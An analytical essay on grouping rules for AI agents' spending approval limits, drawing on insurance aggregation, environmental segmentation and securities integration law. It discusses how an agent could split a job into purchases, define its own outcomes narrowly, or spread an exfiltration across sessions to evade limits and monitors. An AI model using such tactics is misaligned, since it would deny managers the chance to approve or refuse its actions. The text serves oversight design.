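Three insurers won a ruling that the attack was a single occurrence. Together they were responsible for only $112 million of the coverage, according to *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003). Elsewhere the judges found the word "occurrence" ambiguous under New York law and let a jury decide what the parties had meant.

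Two juries then reached different verdicts for different insurers. The first found one event in April 2004, and the second found two that December (PropertyCasualty360, *Court Upholds 2 Different Trade Center Verdicts*, 2006). The second verdict covered nine insurers that had used a different provisional contract. An appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006. Claims Journal (2006) put the resulting entitlement at about $4.6 billion, roughly a billion dollars more than one limit and well short of two.

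Each jury had to decide what a particular group of contracts meant by an event, and those contracts could differ even though the attack was the same, so the split wasn't a mistake by either jury. Similarly, two managers could both set an approval limit of $1,000 per outcome but have different outcomes in mind.

When a contract doesn't indicate how to combine incidents, New York courts use the "unfortunate event" test. A court identifies the incident that gave rise to liability, then considers factors such as how close the incidents were in time and place. In the Second Circuit's *National Liability & Fire Insurance Co. v. Itzkowitz*, a dump box attached to a truck hit a highway overpass and came loose, and other collisions followed. The collisions had a common origin and happened within a short time, but the judges counted three accidents, as Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series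 of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) reports.

### The unities test

English courts have a more explicit method for deciding when losses belong together. It comes from disputes over reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves, and began with an arbitration over a 1970 hijacking. Hijackers took four aircraft and held three of them at Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan. When their demands were not met, they blew up all three within a few minutes of each other. The arbitrator, Michael Kerr, had to decide whether the destruction of the aircraft was one event or three.

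Kerr asked how an informed observer at the airstrip would have described the destruction of the three aircraft. In his view, the answer depended on the degree of unity in cause, place, time, and the circumstances and purposes of the people responsible. He concluded that it was one event, because the hijackers had destroyed the aircraft close together, almost simultaneously, and as the result of a single decision.

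In a 1996 case, Mr Justice Rix applied these unities to Iraq's seizure of 15 Kuwait Airways aircraft during its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Weightmans' *Aggregation in reinsurance* reports that the airline claimed $692 million under a policy that paid at most $300 million for one occurrence. Rix found that all four unities were present and the seizure was one occurrence, although Iraqi forces flew the planes out over several weeks.

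A British Airways plane was at the same airport when the invasion began, but it stayed there until bombing destroyed it about six months later. CMS's *Aggregation of losses arising out of the invasion of Kuwait* explains why the judge in that case treated its loss as a separate event despite the shared location. There was no evidence that the Iraqis intended to deprive British Airways of the plane permanently, and in common-sense terms the airline didn't lose it until the bombing.

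The World Trade Center attack came before English judges too. In the High Court's *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors* (2013), Mr Justice Field reviewed a decision by three arbitrators that the attack was two events for the purposes of four reinsurance contracts. They had reasoned as follows:

- On intention, the hijackings came from a single coordinated plot, but a plan can't by itself be an event.
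- On cause, there were two successful hijackings of two aircraft, and each caused separate losses.
- On time, the hijackings had similar timings, but the deaths and damage from each followed their own course, from the flight to the collapse of the tower.
- On place, the towers belonged to one complex but were separate buildings that "did not stand or fall together".

Field found no error of law. He had to decide only whether the arbitrators were entitled to answer two, not whether two was the only possible answer. Clifford Chance's *Coronavirus, Aggregation and Reinsurance* (2020) describes a different reinsurance dispute, in which a judge used the same test as a guide and concluded that the losses arose from one event, "the WTC attacks".

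Applied to the ledger, the test seems at first to favour the manager's grouping.

| Unity | Desk parts, screen, chairs, installation | Paper, lunch, keyboards |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The office needs a meeting room | Three separate needs |
| Place | One room, though from three vendors | One shop, but different uses around the office |
| Time | Nine days | One day |
| Intention | One job, as the manager sees it | No shared job |

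But someone who applied the test carefully could also use the reasoning in *Aioi* to count four occurrences. If a shared plan isn't an event, the manager's idea of the room doesn't turn four purchases into one. The items don't depend on each other either, since the chairs would still be useful without the screen. Rix himself later described aggregation as an exercise of judgement that the unities can only assist. That may suit a court with weeks to consider one attack, but software that had to classify every purchase would need a rule for how much weight to give each unity.

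### A railway and the oil it would carry

The same question comes up in environmental law before anyone acts, which makes it a closer parallel to an approval limit. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the significant environmental effects of certain projects before approving them. The Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to connect Utah's oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board wrote more than 3,600 pages on the railway's effects. It noted, but didn't fully analyse, the extra oil drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway could bring.

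A lower court ruled that the Board should have studied the drilling and refining in more depth because both were reasonably foreseeable. All eight participating justices disagreed. The majority held that NEPA concerns the project at hand, so an agency doesn't have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that this is true even if those projects are foreseeable or would never happen without the railway. The agency may draw a reasonable and "manageable line".

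The line is drawn between one project and another, regardless of distance. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, note that distant effects of the project itself can still count, such as polluted water that harms fish many miles downstream. In the office agent's case, if installing the screen damaged the floor below, that damage would be an effect of the meeting room. Extra travel by clients who came to use the room might belong to someone else's project.

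The three other justices, led by Justice Sotomayor, gave a narrower reason. A railway of this kind must carry any lawful freight its customers bring, so the Board couldn't have rejected the line because of what would happen to the oil, and therefore didn't need to study those effects. This suggests a useful test for an approval limit: the outcome should include whatever the manager could refuse and might refuse because of its total cost. Under this test, the outcome in this case is the room, but we can tell only because we already know what the manager cares about.

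In The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law*, the law professor Daniel Farber criticised the majority for letting the Board count the economic benefits of the extra oil the railway would lead to, but leave out the environmental harm. An agent could be similarly inconsistent if it justified a $700 screen by saying that the office would get a working meeting room, but didn't count the screen towards the room's cost. A grouping rule could require it to do so.

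Agencies still may not divide one project into pieces to make its effects look smaller, a practice lawyers call segmentation. A regulator had reviewed a gas pipeline upgrade separately from three other projects on the same line, but the D.C. Circuit (2014) described all four as connected, closely related and interdependent. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court also left room for treating projects as one when they are "interrelated and close in time and place." But Kranz and Perls think the Supreme Court's decision may blur the line between separate projects and unlawful segmentation.

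One test for segmentation is whether a piece of work makes sense by itself. The Federal Highway Administration requires a road project to have "independent utility", meaning that it must be usable and worth the money even if nobody improves any other transport in the area. On the ledger, installation fails this test because it is worthless without something to install. The chairs and the screen probably pass. The test would therefore group the installation with whatever Alder installs, but it might leave the other items for the room as separate actions.

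In practice, the decision gives agencies most of the power to draw the line. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed 44 later rulings and found that agencies won more than 80% of them. Some judges inferred a line that the agency had never explained and deferred to it. Agencies were more likely to lose when they ignored obviously adjacent projects or skipped cumulative impact analysis.

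Deferring in this way would be risky for an approval limit. A public agency that defines its project narrowly has less to study. Similarly, an office agent that defines its own outcomes or describes its own purposes could have less to submit for approval.

### Late evidence, many causes and the breadth of an outcome

English courts use hindsight to decide whether losses came from one event. The observer in the unities test knows the true facts, including those nobody could have known at the time. Even so, the question can take years to settle. According to Pinsent Masons' *Equitas v RQ*, the London insurance market spent about five years paying claims for the Kuwait Airways and British Airways planes as though both losses came from one event, the invasion of Kuwait. In 2003 the Court of Appeal held that the losses came from two events.

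An approval rule has to work without that hindsight. Software can regroup old purchases when new evidence arrives, but as with a time window, the office has already paid for the desk parts by day 4. Asking on day 1 what the outcome will be would help only if a plan existed by then, and it would make the grouping depend on intentions again, which the effect rule was supposed to avoid.

Most outcomes also have many causes. The meeting room depends on the four purchases, but also on the lease, the electricity and the carpet from two years ago. If the rule counted everything the room couldn't be used without, it would include the whole cost of the building. The Supreme Court rejected this "but-for" test as too broad for railways. The test can also be too narrow. If an agent emails the same customer list to an outsider twice, neither email is necessary for the disclosure, because the other would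 have been enough.

Insurance law uses a looser standard. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *WTC and aggregation the meaning of arising from one event* (2016) explains that losses "arising out of one event" must have a significant causal link to it and not be remote from it. A person can apply words like "significant" and "remote", but a program needs a more definite rule. CCL's inheritance rule is definite but may include too much. If an agent read and added to the same notes file while preparing every document, almost everything it wrote could have the same ancestry.

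When one purchase contributes to two outcomes, the rule must also specify where to count it. Suppose a $700 screen serves both a meeting room and a training course, and each needs another $500 of equipment. Counting the screen in full both times gives two totals of $1,200, and the agent must request approval for both. Dividing its price equally gives two totals of $850 and no requests, although the office has spent $1,700. Full counting is safer for an approval limit, but the two totals add up to more than the office spent, so the agent should mark the shared item in its requests.

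Even with complete evidence and clear causes, someone must choose how broadly to describe the outcome, as they must with nested purposes. Rix described the Kuwait Airways loss as either the successful invasion of Kuwait or, more narrowly, the capture of the airline's fleet, and found one occurrence either way. But the British Airways plane arguably fits the first description and clearly doesn't fit the second, so the choice of description could have decided the British Airways case.

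The disputes were easier to settle when someone had chosen the description beforehand. The arbitrators in *Aioi* attributed the American ruling that there was a single occurrence to the contract in that case, which defined an occurrence to include all losses from "one cause" or "one series of similar causes". Where the contracts had no clear definition, juries had to settle the question. Similarly, CCL's monitor detected more than twice as many cumulative violations with the user's restriction as without it.

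## Whether every choice of unit must fail

Every grouping rule so far has failed on the ledger or a small variation of it, except when someone wrote down the manager's purposes in advance. This might suggest the stronger claim that every rule must either miss split actions or send unrelated work for approval. If so, a company that sets an approval limit can choose which error to make but can't find a rule that avoids both.

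### The argument and its premises

The case for the claim has four steps:

1. A rule groups steps by features in the record, such as the date, the payee or the budget.
2. Steps that matter together can differ in any of these features.
3. So a rule narrow enough to keep all unrelated steps apart will also separate some related ones, which leaves gaps.
4. A rule broad enough to catch all related steps will also join some unrelated ones, which causes over-escalation.

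Step 1 is hard to dispute, because software can only use what it receives. A language model asked to judge which purchases belong together may read a longer record that includes messages and plans, but it still depends on that record.

Suppose a company's offices in Leeds and York have identical records, in which an agent buys $450 of desk parts and later a $700 wall screen. In Leeds both are for a new meeting room, and the manager wants to approve the combined $1,150. In York the desk parts replace a broken desk and the screen is for reception, so neither needs approval. A rule based on these records must either send the screen for approval in both offices, which is unnecessary in York, or in neither, which bypasses the manager in Leeds. Choosing at random doesn't help, because software that asks for approval with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p in Leeds and p in York. These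 add up to 1, so it's wrong at least half the time in at least one office.

Step 2 fits the ledger surprisingly well. The wall screen differs from every other purchase for the meeting room in day, vendor and budget. The only purchase it shares any of these with is the keyboards, which also came out of the IT budget.

But step 2 is false when the principal cares about something the record measures directly. Every deletion from a customer table affects that table, so a running total for the table catches them all. Step 2 is also false if the manager creates a "Meeting room" label and the agent attaches it correctly to each purchase. The argument therefore applies only when the record doesn't determine which steps the principal would group.

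Steps 3 and 4 follow if "all" means all in any possible office. When the record doesn't settle whether two purchases belong together, a rule will be wrong in some offices whether it joins them or separates them. Only a limit on each purchase never joins unrelated purchases, and only a limit on the total of all purchases never separates related ones. Rules between these extremes can make both errors, though they may make fewer of each.

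A grouping mistake doesn't always cause an approval error. If a rule added a $20 cable for someone's laptop to the meeting room's $2,250, the manager would get the same requests about the room. Some rules make no errors on the ledger, such as one that adds up every purchase except those from Mart. The total would reach $1,150 with the screen, $1,750 with the chairs and $2,250 with the installation, and the paper, lunch and keyboards would go through without a request.

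So the strong claim is false if it means that every rule fails on every ledger. Leaving out Mart works only because the office happened to buy just routine items there. If the agent had bought the screen and the chairs from Mart, the rule would have counted only $950 for the room and missed the job.

### Why combining keys moves the errors

Purchases that share several features seem more likely to belong together, so a company might try to combine keys. The table shows four ways to do this on the ledger, with the usual $1,000 limit. "Following chains" means that if one purchase links to a second and the second to a third, all three go into one group.

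| How the rule combines keys | Largest total | Purchases sent to the manager | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same vendor and same budget | $950 | None | Gap |
| Same vendor or same budget, following chains | $3,300 | Lunch, keyboards, screen, chairs, installation | Needless requests for lunch and keyboards |
| Any two of day, vendor and budget, following chains | $2,000 | Lunch, keyboards, installation | Gap, and all three requests are needless |
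| A vendor rule and a budget rule, side by side | $1,850 | Keyboards, screen, chairs, installation | Needless requests for keyboards and screen |

If purchases must share both a vendor and a budget to be grouped, only the desk parts and the installation go together, for a total of $950. Every other purchase stands alone, so nothing escalates. If sharing either one is enough, all seven purchases form one $3,300 group, and the rule gives the same result as a lifetime cap.

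The chain forms because similarity isn't transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Having the same vendor is transitive, and so is having the same budget, so either key alone divides the ledger into separate groups. But "same vendor or same budget" isn't transitive. The screen and the keyboards share a budget, and the keyboards and the lunch share a vendor, but the screen and the lunch share neither. A rule that puts every linked pair in the same group therefore also puts the screen and the lunch together.

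Statisticians call this effect chaining, a term from clustering methods that join nearby items. It can happen with a single key if the rule allows near matches. If a rule links purchases made within four days of each other, the ledger's purchases on days 1, 4, 8 and 9 all join one chain. An office that bought something at least every four days would have a group that never closed.

A rule therefore gets closer to a limit on each purchase as it requires more features to match, and closer to a single total for everything as it accepts more kinds of link. The two-out-of-three rule falls between these extremes and does worst on this ledger, because it joins the desk parts and the installation to the three routine purchases and leaves out the screen and the chairs.

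Software can avoid chains by adding to each new purchase only the earlier ones directly linked to it. If sharing either a vendor or a budget counts as a link, the manager gets requests about the same four purchases as in the last row of the table. But the purchases then don't form fixed groups, because the purchase of paper counts with both the desk parts and the lunch, which don't count with each other. The manager would see a different list with each request, and none would be the list of purchases for the meeting room.

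### A total for everything

A company could instead limit total spending. If the manager is concerned with how much money leaves the account, a single total has no gap and doesn't combine anything the manager would keep separate. But once spending reaches the limit, every later purchase needs approval, so in practice someone has to renew the allowance.

Suppose the manager resets the total to zero after each approval, instead of leaving approved purchases in it as before. The lunch brings the first total to $1,100, and the manager approves it. The keyboards and the screen bring the next total to $1,100, and so do the chairs and the installation after that. The manager gets three requests instead of five, and the last is justified because the chairs and the installation are both for the meeting room.

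However, the renewals divide the spending into windows that end after the office has spent a certain amount rather than after a certain time. If the agent had bought everything except the installation, the room would have cost $1,750, but no window's total would have included more than $700 of it. The gap would have returned, even though the manager had answered two requests.

### Several limits at once

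Several limits can help if they miss different split jobs. If one rule misses 30% of split jobs, another misses 40%, and the misses are independent, a split job gets past both only 12% of the time. But the manager gets the needless requests from both rules.

*Bounded Agents*, from August 2026, sets six ceilings for each session, and an action must stay within all of them. The ceilings limit how many times agents can hand over work, how much they can affect in total, how many irreversible effects they can cause, how sensitive the data can be, how far they can combine actions across domains, and how much they can spend on computing.

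The system measures how much agents affect by scoring each resource on how many people or systems depend on it, how hard a change is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. In the paper's examples, a user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. If the ceiling were 1.0, an agent could change seven calendar entries, but none after changing the database.

The system also requires approval for any single action whose impact score is above a threshold. If an agent splits a large action into pieces that each fall below the threshold, the pieces still add up towards the ceilings. The system blocks any action that would exceed a ceiling, rather than sending it to a person for approval.

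The layers share a weakness because they all last for one session. *Bounded Agents* reports that the system blocked 23 of 24 attack variants aimed at prohibited outcomes. The remaining one got through by reading data in one session and sending it in another. Limits that use the same window don't fail independently, so the 12% calculation wouldn't apply to them.

Layers also stop some legitimate work. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full set of checks, which includes much more than the ceilings, reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points. Letting a simulated person approve some of the blocked actions cut the loss to 8.6 points.

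In *AESP* (March 2026), adding a check to a policy can only make it stricter, but adding another policy can loosen control, because the most permissive matching policy applies. For example, an emergency policy that allows payments of up to $1,000 would override an everyday limit of $100 unless the emergency policy's conditions excluded ordinary purchases.

*AESP* also keeps a separate total for each asset, and it treats the same digital currency on two blockchains as two assets. No combined cap covers both, so an agent with a daily limit of $1,000 on each could spend $2,000 in a day.

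### Random review and milder responses

A company can also review some purchases at random. Suppose each purchase has a 10% chance of being checked by a person, whatever its size. The chance that at least one of the four meeting-room purchases is checked is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the agent splits the job into ten purchases, the chance rises to 65%, so splitting makes review more likely. The reviewer would still need to see other recent purchases, because someone who sees only the chairs can't tell that they're part of the meeting-room job.

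If reviewers select dollars at random instead of purchases, it doesn't matter how a job is divided. When each dollar has a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection, a $2,250 job has about a 36% chance of review, whether it is one purchase or fifty. Auditors use a similar method called monetary unit sampling. This method works without defining one action, but it can't replace an approval limit, because nearly two-thirds of jobs this size would go ahead without review. The three routine purchases would also have a 19% chance of causing at least one review.

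A milder response makes each error less harmful. Instead of holding a purchase, software can notify the manager or collect several purchases into one request. If it only sent a notice about the lunch and the keyboards, the manager would lose a few seconds and nobody would have to wait. Putting both in one request at the end of the day would also reduce interruptions, but the team lunch would arrive after everyone had gone home.

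*Bounded Agents* offers three responses to an action outside the declared task: deny it, allow it with extra logging, or allow it and flag it. It suggests that companies start with one of the milder responses and become stricter as their task descriptions improve. An office could similarly send a notice when a broad total crosses $1,000 and hold a purchase only when a narrower total does. Notices work best when the manager can still undo the purchase, which may be possible for the desk parts but not for the installer's time.

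### Rules and standards

All these rules define in advance what counts as one action. A company could instead tell its agents to ask before any unusually large project, and decide later whether they should have asked. Legal scholars call this kind of instruction a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because people have to work out what they require and a judge has to do so again for each case. People can also find out more easily what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it.

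This suggests that rules are better for questions that come up often. Suppose a grouping rule takes 40 hours to write and test, and software then applies it with almost no further work, while a person needs ten minutes per purchase to apply a standard. The rule saves time overall after 240 purchases. At the ledger's rate, that would take about ten months, but a company with a thousand such agents would reach 240 purchases on the first day.

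Kaplow also separates timing from complexity. A rule may cover too much or too little, as people often complain, because that particular rule is simple. A more detailed rule could classify purchases as finely as a standard does. But for an approval limit, a standard also lets whoever applies it use evidence that arrives later, which extra detail in a rule can't do. By day 9 the installer's order may show that the desk parts were for a meeting room, a fact no rule could have used on day 1.

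A language model could make standards easier to apply, since it can evaluate each purchase before payment. But it would have to do so without hindsight. On day 1, it would have no more information about the desk parts than any other software with the same record.

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* that a standard lets a regulator learn from what regulated parties do and set better requirements. But parties that guess the requirement wrong then have to pay to adjust, and a party that is large relative to the market may choose its conduct to influence the requirement. A fixed rule avoids this posturing. Similarly, if a company looked at past orders to decide what normally counts as one purchase, an agent that placed most of the orders could influence the answer, even by accident.

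### What counts as one offering of securities

US securities law has used both rules and standards to decide what counts as one action. A company that sells shares or other securities must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions depend on how much the company raises or whether it advertises to the public, so a company could try to avoid registration by dividing one offering into several that each qualify for an exemption. Under the integration doctrine, regulators can treat the pieces as one offering.

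The SEC's *Facilitating Capital Formation and Expanding Investment Opportunities* (2021) sets out the doctrine's history and the rules that replaced much of it. The SEC first described integration in 1933. In releases from 1961 and 1962, it listed five factors to consider:

- whether the offerings are part of a single plan of financing
- whether they involve the same class of security
- whether they take place at about the same time
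- whether investors pay in the same form
- whether the offerings have the same general purpose

In 1982 the SEC added a time window for Regulation D, a common group of exemptions. Offerings more than six months before or after a Regulation D offering didn't count as part of it. Whether closer offerings counted depended on the facts, including the five factors. JD Supra's *On the Right Track* explains that it was unclear which factors mattered most.

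In November 2020 the SEC replaced the five factors with a general principle. Offerings stay separate if the company can show, on the facts, that each one either meets the registration requirements or qualifies for an exemption. Four safe harbours protect certain offerings from integration without this analysis. One generally covers offerings more than 30 days apart, down from six months. None of this protects a "plan or scheme to evade" registration, even if each offering technically complies.

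The five factors helped decide whether several offerings were really one. Under the new principle, the main question is whether each offering is lawful by itself. This is closer to limiting each purchase and banning evasion.

The Consumer Federation of America similarly argued that the change abandoned the original goal of stopping companies from artificially dividing an offering. Another critic, a committee of the Maryland State Bar Association, wanted regulators to decide whether offerings were functionally the same before deciding whether the combined offering qualified for an exemption. It also said it knew of no significant problems with the five factors.

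The SEC replied that the new framework was clearer and would help companies raise money. It added that the typical company using Regulation D was two years old and raised $1.5 million, and that a registered offering probably wouldn't suit it. This is partly an argument about how much harm a miss does. If most of these companies would never have registered an offering anyway, allowing them several exempt ones harms investors less than it might seem.

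The general principle has since prompted a request for a more definite rule. Some private offerings can't include buyers the company found through public advertising, unless it had a substantive relationship with them before the offering began. Jenkins (2025), in *Integration*, describes a letter to the SEC from two lawyers, Stan Keller and Richard Leisner, about the lack of a time limit on this restriction. Someone who responded to an advertisement for a different offering more than a year ago could still be ineligible, and selling to that person could make the company lose its exemption for the whole offering. The lawyers asked for a cooling-off period, which would bring back a time window.

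The SEC's staff are also still explaining how the rule applies. Free Writings' *More CDI Updates from the SEC Including More Clarity on Integration Rules* (2026) lists new guidance that an effective registration statement doesn't automatically raise integration concerns. Whether a company had a substantive relationship with a buyer still depends on the facts.

An office could copy this design with a limit on each purchase, safe harbours for routine supplies, and a ban on evasion. The rules would be easy to follow and would avoid needless requests. But the agent could still buy the four items for the meeting room without approval if it bought them separately just to get better prices, because the ban covers only splitting meant to evade the limit.

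### Comparing the cost of errors

If a company can't avoid all errors, it can compare what they cost:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + needless requests × cost of a needless request

Suppose missing a job like the meeting room costs $300 on average, because the manager might have changed or refused it, and a needless request costs $10 in time and attention. The table compares three rules on the ledger, then shows what happens if one detail changes.

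| Rule | Misses | Needless requests | Cost | Cost if one detail changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each purchase | 1 | 0 | $300 | $300 with either change below |
| Rolling seven-day total | 0 | 2 | $20 | $320 if the agent spaces the room purchases eight days apart |
| Total for each budget | 0 | 1 | $10 | $320 if the agent charges the chairs to Events |

The budget rule costs the least on the original ledger, but changing one budget code makes it cost more than a limit on each purchase, because the manager would get needless requests about the screen and the installation and still miss the job. If the agent charged the chairs to Events in a fraction e of such jobs, the budget rule would cost $10 + $310e on average. That exceeds the $20 cost of the seven-day total once e is above about 3%.

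The ranking also depends on how common such jobs are. Suppose most nine-day periods have only the three routine purchases, and every period starts with a total of zero. The seven-day rule then causes one needless request in each routine period, while the limit on each purchase causes none. With the same invented costs, the limit on each purchase costs less if fewer than about one period in 29 includes a job like the meeting room.

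This formula leaves out how early a rule triggers a justified request. The first such request comes after the office has spent $450 on the room under the seven-day rule and $1,150 under the budget rule. If each dollar spent before that request adds five cents to the cost, the seven-day rule costs $42.50 and the budget rule $67.50, which reverses their order.

It also treats every needless request as equally costly, although approval fatigue could make the hundredth cost more than the first.

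A company that can't put a price on a miss could set maximum error rates instead. *Bounded Agents* suggests choosing the threshold for single-action approval so that fewer than 1% of actions wrongly go ahead without approval and the approval burden stays below 15%. If the burden means the share of actions that need approval, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could still send a person almost 150 requests daily.

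An overall block rate can also hide a failure to catch split actions. *AESP* proposes a test with 1,000 unauthorised requests and a target of blocking at least 90% of them automatically. About 950 of the requests break a condition on their own. The other 50 or so pass every check individually but together form a suspicious pattern, such as using up the daily allowance in minutes. A system could meet the target without catching any of these patterns.

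### How much of the claim survives

The strong claim holds for rules that have to infer which steps belong together from a record that lacks the information to decide. Combining keys, adding limits and adjusting thresholds can reduce the errors, but these methods can't distinguish the Leeds office from the York office. The claim doesn't hold when the limit covers something that can be counted directly from the record, such as deletions from a table, or when the principal has already told the software which steps belong together. Even where the claim holds, some rules are worse than others. On the original ledger, the invented costs ranged from $10 to $300.

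Labelling each purchase with its purpose may be cheaper than looking for a better way to infer it. If each label cost $2, labelling all seven purchases would cost $14, which is between the costs of the budget rule and the seven-day rule. Labels don't depend on the vendor, date or budget. If the agent mislabelled one of the four room purchases, at least $1,550 would remain under "Meeting room", so the manager would still hear about the job. Mislabelling two could hide it, because without the screen and the chairs the total would be only $950.
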